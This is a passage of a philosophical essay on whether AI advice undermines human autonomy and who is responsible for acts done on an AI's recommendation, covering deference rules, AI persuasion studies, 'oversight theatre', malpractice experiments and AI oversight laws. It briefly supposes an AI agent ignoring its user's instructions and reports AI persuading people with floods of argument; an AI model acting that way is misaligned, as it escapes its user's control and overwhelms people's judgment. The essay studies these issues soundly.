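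By this standard, the diagnostic system would easily qualify as an authority for the doctor who uses it. Zagzebski says her account covers even thermometers and satellite navigation.

In one of Zagzebski's examples, someone who can't find a lecture room follows a group of people she knows are going to the lecture. McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, doubts that this involves authority, because the group hasn't told her anything. A gardener who copies his neighbour's methods isn't obeying the neighbour, and a driver who takes the exit her navigation device shows isn't obeying the device, even if she doesn't consider any other route.

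He also doubts that Raz's idea of pre-emption makes sense for beliefs. Exclusionary reasons concern action, and a person can choose not to act on a consideration. But reasons for belief have to bear on whether a claim is true. "Disregard the scan" is an instruction, not a claim, so nothing could be evidence for it.

McMyler may be right that an AI system has no authority over a doctor's beliefs, but this may matter less than it seems to. When a more reliable system disagrees with her reading of a scan, the disagreement is evidence that her reading is probably wrong. If she accepts that, she will give her reading very little weight, whether or not any reason excludes it from consideration. She then relies on her own judgment about as little as she would if the system had authority over her beliefs.

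### Where belief and action come apart

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought that authority over belief differs from authority over action. A soldier can think an order is mistaken and still carry it out, but nobody can believe a claim on an expert's word while thinking it is false.

McMyler considers this difference overblown. The soldier has decided to carry out the order, so she thinks only that the act would have been a bad idea without it. Belief can work the same way. Suppose a friend tells you that something very improbable once happened to her. You argue with her, and she says you will just have to believe her. You may reasonably do so, even though you wouldn't have believed the story without her word.

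He is right that in both cases someone else's word can override a person's own judgment. But the soldier can still think the order is foolish, and can tell her commander so afterwards. A doctor who has come to believe that her patient needs surgery no longer has an objection to raise. In this respect, advice can displace more of a person's judgment than a command does, because it changes her opinion as well as her action.

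Anscombe also observed that someone with authority can make an action right by deciding on it, whereas no expert can make a claim true by asserting it. McMyler accepts this for cases like driving on the right, but not for all commands. An arbitrator who orders a builder to pay compensation has to find out whether he broke his contract, and her ruling can't change the answer. The ruling gives him a reason to pay, just as a scientist's word gives people a reason to believe her.

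There is a better case for the difference. The only good reason to believe something is evidence that it is true, so if a system is very reliable about which treatment gives longer survival, and nothing suggests that it is wrong today, the doctor needs no other reason to believe its answer. But what she should do also depends on what the patient wants, how much the operation would burden him and whether another patient needs the operating theatre more urgently.

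*Anscombe, Anarchism, and Authority* discusses Anscombe's example of a financial adviser who tells a client that owning a launderette would make her wealthy and that there is room for one in a certain place. The adviser can supply both facts, but he can't make it her aim to be rich. If she doesn't care much about money, she can believe everything he says and still not open a launderette.

If an AI gives people only facts, a rule that it may advise but not command protects much of their autonomy, because they still have to decide what they want and what they owe to other people.

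### "You ought to do this"

But people often ask an AI for more than facts. Suppose two women each inherit a house where her brother still lives, and each asks an AI whether to sell. One reads "Sell the house", takes it as an instruction, and sells. The other reads "All things considered, you ought to sell the house", believes it, and sells. Neither has thought about where her brother would go or whether the money matters more to her than he does.

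The woman who took advice used no more judgment about the sale than the woman who obeyed. Either woman may have considered whether the AI was trustworthy. The one who took advice could also believe that she ought to sell and keep putting it off, but the delay would do little to protect her autonomy.

Believing still has one real advantage. If the woman who believes the AI later learns that it didn't know about her brother, she loses most of her reason to think she should sell, and she can reconsider at once. The other woman may feel bound by the instruction until the AI withdraws it. A complier has this same advantage over an obedient person. But it depends on finding out what the AI didn't know, which someone who simply believes the answer may never try to do.

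Anscombe suggests another reply, that no one can act on advice without using her own judgment. She allows that people can accept beliefs without reflection, especially beliefs that make no difference to what they do. But to act on what someone says, a person has to apply it to her own situation, and so "one can hardly escape being one's own pilot". If a priest tells a man to be honest with his brother, the man still has to decide what to say and when.

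This is true of most human advice, which tends to be general, but less true of an AI that drafts the message to the brother and suggests sending it on Sunday evening. The man then only has to decide whether to send it. The more detailed the advice is, the less he has to work out for himself, so an AI that only advises could leave him with less to think about than a commander who gave him a vague order.

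### Explorers and moral questions

Wolff would agree that advice can replace a person's judgment. He doesn't object to trusting others on factual questions, as we trust an explorer's report, but he objects to taking moral advice that way, even when nobody has given an order. So he would find it no more acceptable for the nurse to take an AI's word that she ought to report her colleague than to obey an order to do so.

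Some recent philosophers agree with him about moral testimony. *Anscombe, Anarchism, and Authority* describes Alison Hills's example of Eleanor, who takes a friend's word that eating meat is wrong. Eleanor may be correct, but Hills thinks she doesn't understand why it is wrong, and so may misjudge a new case, such as whether to buy leather shoes. Robert Howell adds that people's moral beliefs should express their own characters, and that beliefs borrowed from someone else don't.

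The article replies with Anscombe's comparison between conscience and memory. Suppose a lecturer wants to know whether she attended every faculty meeting last year. She can't remember December, so she checks the minutes. It would be absurd for a colleague to insist that she rely on her own memory. Anscombe thought that only a fool treats his memory as the last word about the past, or his unaided conscience as the last word about what to do.

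On this view, people can defer well or badly. In the article's example, two students adopt their professor's view of vegetarianism, but only one of them, Devan, does something wrong. Devan hasn't done the reading and goes along with the professor out of laziness. Evan has followed the arguments and finds both sides equally convincing, so he asks someone who knows more.

This is persuasive about Evan, who would gain little by going over the same arguments for another week. It also fits how children learn right and wrong, since they could hardly learn anything if they believed only what they could work out themselves. But the comparison with memory has a weakness. The lecturer can trust the minutes because the secretary wrote them at the time and other people who were there can confirm them, but there is no such record of what is right. Evan can tell that his professor has read more than he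 has, but it is harder to tell whether her conclusions are better, and harder still with an AI.

Anscombe thought parents and teachers have a right to expect children to be generally prepared to believe them, but no right to be believed about every particular claim. In the article's example, a student called Elias asks his mother whether he may use AI to write an essay, and she says it would be wrong. She could fairly complain if he never believed her about such things, but not merely because he doubts her this time. If even a parent's moral authority is this limited, an AI's moral advice could hardly settle a question for anyone who still had doubts.

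### Lange's four exceptions

Lange prefers the total evidence view to pre-emption because he wants people to keep using their own judgment even when an AI answers factual questions better than they do. He worries that users will assume a system with an excellent record has already considered everything they know. AI systems also tend not to show the hesitation that can reveal a human expert's doubts. And if a doctor discards her own reasons in favour of an unexplained verdict, she has no reasons left that she understands.

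In practice, he thinks, she should withhold or reconsider her deference in any of four situations:

- *Domain.* The question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system.
- *Reliability.* There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- *Conflict.* A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees with it.
- *New evidence.* The doctor has reasons of her own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

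Otherwise, she defers, which leaves less room for her own judgment than the phrase "total evidence" suggests. Her own reading of the scan doesn't exempt her, because the system has already examined the scan and she isn't comparably reliable. If they disagree about the same evidence, she has to give way, as she would if the verdict had replaced her reasons.

If their mistakes are independent, the doctor and the system disagree in 23 cases out of 100. If one of Lange's exceptions applies in 10 cases out of 100, and is no more common when they disagree, she will have grounds for withholding deference in only about 2 of those 23 disagreements. In the other 21, she will give a treatment she wouldn't have chosen. This is probably good for her patients, given how often such a doctor makes things worse by overriding the system, but it hardly amounts to weighing all her evidence in each case.

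Even the exception for new evidence may leave her little to decide. Lange suggests that a user with new evidence could either weigh it against the AI's conclusion or give it to the AI and ask for an updated assessment. The second option is often sensible, but it lets the AI judge how much her evidence matters. The updated assessment then takes account of everything she knows, so the exception no longer applies.

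Lange also hopes that watching for exceptions will keep experts from losing their skills. It would preserve some skills, but noticing that a patient is six years old, when the hospital tested the system only on adults, takes a different skill from reading a scan. A doctor might stay alert to such problems for years while getting worse at reading scans.

His rule mostly protects her judgment about when to trust the system, which matters because somebody has to notice when a system is working outside its domain. She also has more room for judgment at present than the arithmetic suggests, because Lange thinks few current systems easily meet his standards for deference.

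Lange's rule leaves much more room for personal judgment on moral questions, although he doesn't discuss them separately. Nobody can test moral advice the way a hospital tests a diagnostic system, so moral questions seem to fall outside every system's validated domain. Someone who followed the rule would then rely on AI for facts and decide for herself what her obligations are, which is roughly what Wolff wanted.

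### Being persuaded

A person who refuses to take an AI's word can ask for its arguments instead. Wolff would approve, since this is how his mathematicians learn from one another. But an argument can change someone's mind without giving her much chance to assess it.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. In their first study, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them of that position. After about 14 minutes of conversation, people rated their agreement again. The researchers compared each effect with that of a chat unrelated to politics.

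Ordinary people recruited online raised agreement with a position by 4.7 points, people who had done best in an earlier persuasion tournament by 7.2, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had helped to choose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still beat them by 4.6 points, which puts the AI effect at about 13 points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI came to support the position, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to people, depending on the group.

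The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote and how fast. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. In a second study, 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They still lost to it by 4.1 points. But when the researchers made an AI write short replies at a human pace, it did no better than the coached debaters.

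These results don't show that the AI misled anyone. The researchers instructed it to persuade people by giving them information, and some people may have changed their minds for good reasons. The study measured whether people moved towards a position, not whether the position was right. Also, when someone asks an AI for advice, it may not be trying to persuade her of anything in particular.

Still, six replies of 294 words come to nearly 1,800 words of political argument, more than anyone can check in a quarter of an hour. Some people may have felt they were following a proof when they just couldn't answer so many claims at once. Knowing about the subject helped only a little. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less.

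AI persuasion can also affect what people do. In a final study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. The donors had no duty to obey the AI. Their money went to a good cause, but the same ability could raise money for a worse one, and a rule against AI commands would not prevent that.

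A person who obeys an order knows she is doing what someone else wants, and she can ask what right that person has to command her. If an AI persuades her instead, she will probably regard the conclusion as her own and so have less reason to ask. An AI that argued well for whatever its owner wanted could therefore threaten her moral autonomy more than one that gave her orders.

She can, however, examine the arguments, a protection that people under orders may lack. The tie between the slower AI and the debaters suggests that she would do better to take them in smaller amounts. She could ask for one argument at a time and check it before asking for the next, as a mathematician checks the steps of a proof.

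## Who is responsible for an act done on an AI's instruction

If an AI persuades a man to give £20 to charity, he has still made the donation himself. Wolff thinks that people who obey, even slaves, are also responsible for what they do. It seems to follow that "the AI told me to" is never an excuse.

"Responsible" can mean several things. A person is to blame if she did wrong and others may fairly resent her for it. She is answerable if others may fairly demand that she explain and justify what she did. She is legally liable if a court can punish her or make her pay. Suppose a woman's dog, which has always been gentle, bites a child. She probably isn't to blame, but the child's parents can fairly expect an explanation from her, and in many places she would have to pay the medical bills.

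Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe several ways to answer such a demand. A person can justify what she did, which means denying that it was wrong. She can offer an excuse, admitting that it was wrong but explaining why blaming her would be unfair. She can say that the harm wasn't hers to prevent, or that she didn't cause it. If none of these answers is true, she can apologise.

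Suppose the doctor follows the diagnostic system and her patient gets the wrong treatment. When his family asks why, "the system recommended it" is a poor answer by itself. It is a much better answer if she can add that the system is right more often than she is and that nothing about this patient suggested a mistake. She can't add that if she obeyed without ever asking whether the system was any good.

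The nurse who reported her colleague on an AI's word is in a worse position. Her colleague can fairly ask why she thought it right to put his career at risk. She would have to answer with facts about his case, such as how dangerous the false records were and why she didn't speak to him first. If she never thought about these things, she can only repeat what the AI wrote. Since other people may be entitled to her reasons, she had a reason to think the question through even if Wolff is wrong about the duty to be autonomous.

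### Following orders

Soldiers accused of war crimes often say they were following orders. Under the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, this excuses a soldier only if he was legally obliged to obey, he didn't know the order was unlawful, and it wasn't manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. Some philosophers think a legitimate state's order can clear a soldier of wrongdoing even in an unjust war, a view Renzo rejects.

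A doctor who followed an AI couldn't use a defence like the soldier's, because she has no legal obligation to obey the AI. If her hospital had ordered her to follow it, she would be more like the soldier, but her commander would be the hospital. She may still have the ordinary excuse that she didn't know the treatment was wrong. She would have the same excuse if a laboratory, which has no authority to command her, had sent her a false test result. The AI's recommendation can excuse her because it was good evidence, whether or not it was phrased as an order.

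A human commander can also be to blame for an act he orders. A court can try him, and his victims can ask him why he gave the order. The company that makes a diagnostic system can retrain or withdraw it, but it is hard to see how this would punish the system. So it may seem that someone else must take the AI's share of the blame, perhaps the doctor, the hospital that deployed the system or the company that developed it.

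This assumes that blame comes in shares. Baum and colleagues deny that responsibility is like a pie, in which a bigger slice for one person leaves less for everyone else. They seem to be right. A commander who orders a massacre isn't less guilty because a hundred soldiers carried it out, nor is each soldier guilty of only a hundredth of it. Likewise, the doctor's blame depends on what she did and what she knew, and it doesn't increase because the system can't be blamed. Compensation does come in shares, since a family that has lost £500,000 should get it back only once.

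### When nobody seems to be responsible

Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when an AI causes harm and no one is responsible for it. The usual argument is that people are responsible for a harm only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it. An AI that acts by itself may cause harm that its user could neither control nor foresee. Its developers may not have been able to foresee it either, and the AI itself can't be responsible, so no one is responsible for the harm.

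Baum and colleagues give the example of a research leader whose AI agent handles dozens of items of her correspondence an hour. It might forward an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, or decline so many meetings with a student that he no longer has a supervisor in practice. She could prevent this by approving every message, but she would then have little reason to use the agent.

They reply that her responsibility doesn't depend on her controlling each message. Her job gives her a duty to guard against certain harms, including leaks of confidential work and neglect of her students. She can do this by giving the agent clear instructions, telling it what to refer to her, and reviewing what it has done afterwards. If she never told it that students matter more than routine requests, or never looked at its records, she is at fault in the ordinary way. If she gave good instructions and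 the agent ignored them, the company that provided it is responsible. Both may be responsible for the same harm.

This reply is hardest to defend when everyone took reasonable precautions and the harm happened anyway. The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people aren't answerable for harm they had no opportunity to avoid, and people can't avoid harm they can't foresee. Maximilian Kiener, one of the paper's co-authors, answers that the research leader had an earlier opportunity, when she chose her precautions, so she owes the student an account even if she did nothing wrong. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability, by analogy with offences for which the prosecution needn't prove intention or negligence.

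This is a good reply, but it fills only part of the gap. It guarantees that someone owes the student an explanation, whereas he may want someone to blame or someone to pay. Baum and colleagues leave the question of payment open. There may be no gap to fill in the case of blame. If a patient dies from an allergy that no doctor could have detected, people don't usually insist that someone is to blame.

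The argument for a gap is also weak in the doctor's case. She controls which treatment the patient gets. She can foresee that the system will be wrong about roughly 5 in every 100 patients, though not which ones, and she accepts that risk because she would make more mistakes without the system.

More worryingly, a person may have control only in name. Suppose a hospital makes a doctor approve 240 of an AI's recommendations in an eight-hour shift, which gives her two minutes for each. The company that sells the AI tells its customers that a doctor always makes the final decision, but she has no time to make one. Baum and colleagues call this "oversight theatre". It would be unfair to blame her for missing a mistake that would take twenty minutes to find. The hospital is at fault for setting the pace, and so is the company if it knew how the hospital was using its system.

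### Four ways a disagreement can end

Suppose the doctor has the habits described earlier, so that when she disagrees with the system she overrides half of its mistakes and a fifth of its correct verdicts. They disagree about 23 patients in every 100:

| What she does | Was the system right? | Patients | Treatment | She is at fault if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | Yes | 15.2 | Right | she ignored strong evidence against it |
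| Follows | No | 2 | Wrong | she ignored strong evidence against it |
| Overrides | Yes | 3.8 | Wrong | she had little more than a hunch |
| Overrides | No | 2 | Right | she had little more than a hunch |

Whether a clinician is at fault depends on what she did and what she knew, not on whether the AI turned out to be right. If she overrides it on a hunch and her patient recovers, she was lucky, because she took the same risk with his health as she did when her hunches harmed other patients.

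A malpractice claim requires an injury, so when a doctor overrules the system and the patient does well, nobody sues, whether the decision was reckless or justified. Courts therefore never hear about the patients whom doctors saved by overruling the system.

According to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), American and German law both judge a doctor by whether she acted as a competent doctor would have in the circumstances. Both used to rely more on what doctors customarily did. Under this standard, a doctor could be negligent in following a system she knows is better than she is, for instance if she has noticed that the scan belongs to another patient. How much checking she owes her patient presumably depends on how likely a mistake is and how bad it would be. Renzo says the same about soldiers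 checking their orders.

Refusing to follow the system can be negligent too. When the doctor and the system disagree and she has no new evidence, her preferred treatment has only about a 17 per cent chance of being right. A doctor who knowingly chose a drug with a 17 per cent chance of being right over one with an 83 per cent chance would surely be negligent if the two possible mistakes were equally serious, and it is hard to see why it should matter that the odds came from a machine.

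She has a better defence if she reasonably doubted the system's figures, or if few competent doctors used such systems. That defence weakens as good evidence about the system becomes easier to find.

### What mock jurors think

Some legal scholars expected malpractice law to discourage doctors from following AI, because courts tend to favour standard care and an AI might recommend something else. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this on 2,000 American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and analysed responses from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included the doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas American juries decide between experts hired by each side.

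Participants read about Ella, a woman with ovarian cancer. Her doctor consulted the hospital's AI system and then gave her either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one. The AI had recommended either that dose or the other. In every version the doctor's decision harmed Ella, and participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made it. These were the average ratings from the Americans:

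| Dose the doctor gave | The AI recommended this dose | The AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Ratings were 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose the doctor gave, whichever dose that was, and 0.29 points higher when the doctor gave the standard dose. So following the AI seems to have protected the doctor at least as much as following standard practice did. German doctors rated the nonstandard dose about three-quarters of a point higher when the AI had recommended it, but the AI's recommendation made no clear difference to how they rated the standard dose. Ordinary Germans seem to have cared more about whether the doctor followed standard care than whether the doctor followed the AI.

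These effects are modest. Even the American doctor who departed from both standard care and the AI's advice scored above the middle of the scale. The experiment also used only one story, while real jurors hear days of evidence. But the experiment does not support the prediction that jurors would punish doctors for following an AI.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues found larger differences in an experiment described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). More than 1,300 people judged imaginary lawsuits against a radiologist. In one, he had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. About 56 per cent sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI, half did when an AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters did when an AI had found it.

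Judging him more harshly in that version is partly reasonable, since he dismissed a warning. But how bad this was depends on how often such warnings are right. Suppose 5 scans in 100 show bleeding, and the AI flags all of these along with 10 healthy ones. Only a third of its warnings are then correct, and a radiologist who looks carefully and dismisses one will usually be right. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI is "magic" and makes no mistakes. Information about its mistakes made participants more lenient. When the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleeding, and participants learned how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third.

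The same group later tested whether it matters how the radiologist uses the AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 people read about a radiologist who missed bleeding that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75 per cent thought he had failed in his duty to the patient when he had looked at the scan only once, after the AI's warning, compared with 53 per cent when he had also looked at it before the warning. His mistake and the patient's brain damage were the same in both cases, so participants seem to have been judging how careful he was. AJMC (2026) notes that the study can't predict real verdicts, and that reading a scan twice might not protect a radiologist when the AI misses something.

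Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, worries that radiologists will agree with AI to protect themselves, and that patients will have needless tests as a result. For example, suppose jurors find against a doctor 75 per cent of the time when she wrongly overrides an AI and 50 per cent of the time when she wrongly follows it. If she wanted only to avoid losing a lawsuit, she would override the AI only when it had less than a 40 per cent chance of being right. If both mistakes were equally bad for her patient, the patient would want her to override it whenever that chance was below 50 per cent. So at 45 per cent, she would follow the AI to protect herself, and her patient would be worse off.

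### What the law requires of the human

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. As Baum and colleagues describe it, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, monitor how it works and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system. These rules are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

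The article requires that a person be able to override the system, but it doesn't specify when she should. A doctor who monitored a system properly and followed all its recommendations for a year might fully comply with it. The article also doesn't settle who is to blame when she follows a bad recommendation.

California has gone further in employment law. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or fire someone. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reports that a manager can't simply approve the system's decision, but must have other evidence for it. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* gives performance reviews as an example. Employers who rely mainly on such a system will also have to arrange human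 review, notify workers and give them access to data, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 July 2027. It still allows AI managers, as Kobie (2026) points out in *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*.

A manager who wants to agree with the system can probably find something to support it. Suppose it recommends firing 100 people and is wrong about 10 of them. If 5 of those 10 have a bad review in their files, a manager who treats any bad review as enough will still fire those 5. The rule would be worth having because it would save the other 5, but the manager might never ask whether the system was right.

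A similar rule would work badly for the doctor. If she could follow the diagnostic system only when her own reading of the scan supported it, the system would never correct her mistakes. But two differences between the cases help to justify California's rule. A hospital can test a diagnostic system on patients whose outcomes it knows, while people often disagree about who deserved to be fired. And a fired worker can fairly demand reasons from his employer, whereas a patient mainly wants to get better.

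California has also passed AB 1979, which, PYMNTS reports, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment. It isn't obvious whether a doctor who nearly always follows a diagnostic system would violate the law. Raz would say that she uses her judgment when she decides to rely on the system because of its record, while Wolff would say that she has let it make the final decision. A court applying the law to her might have to decide which of them was right.
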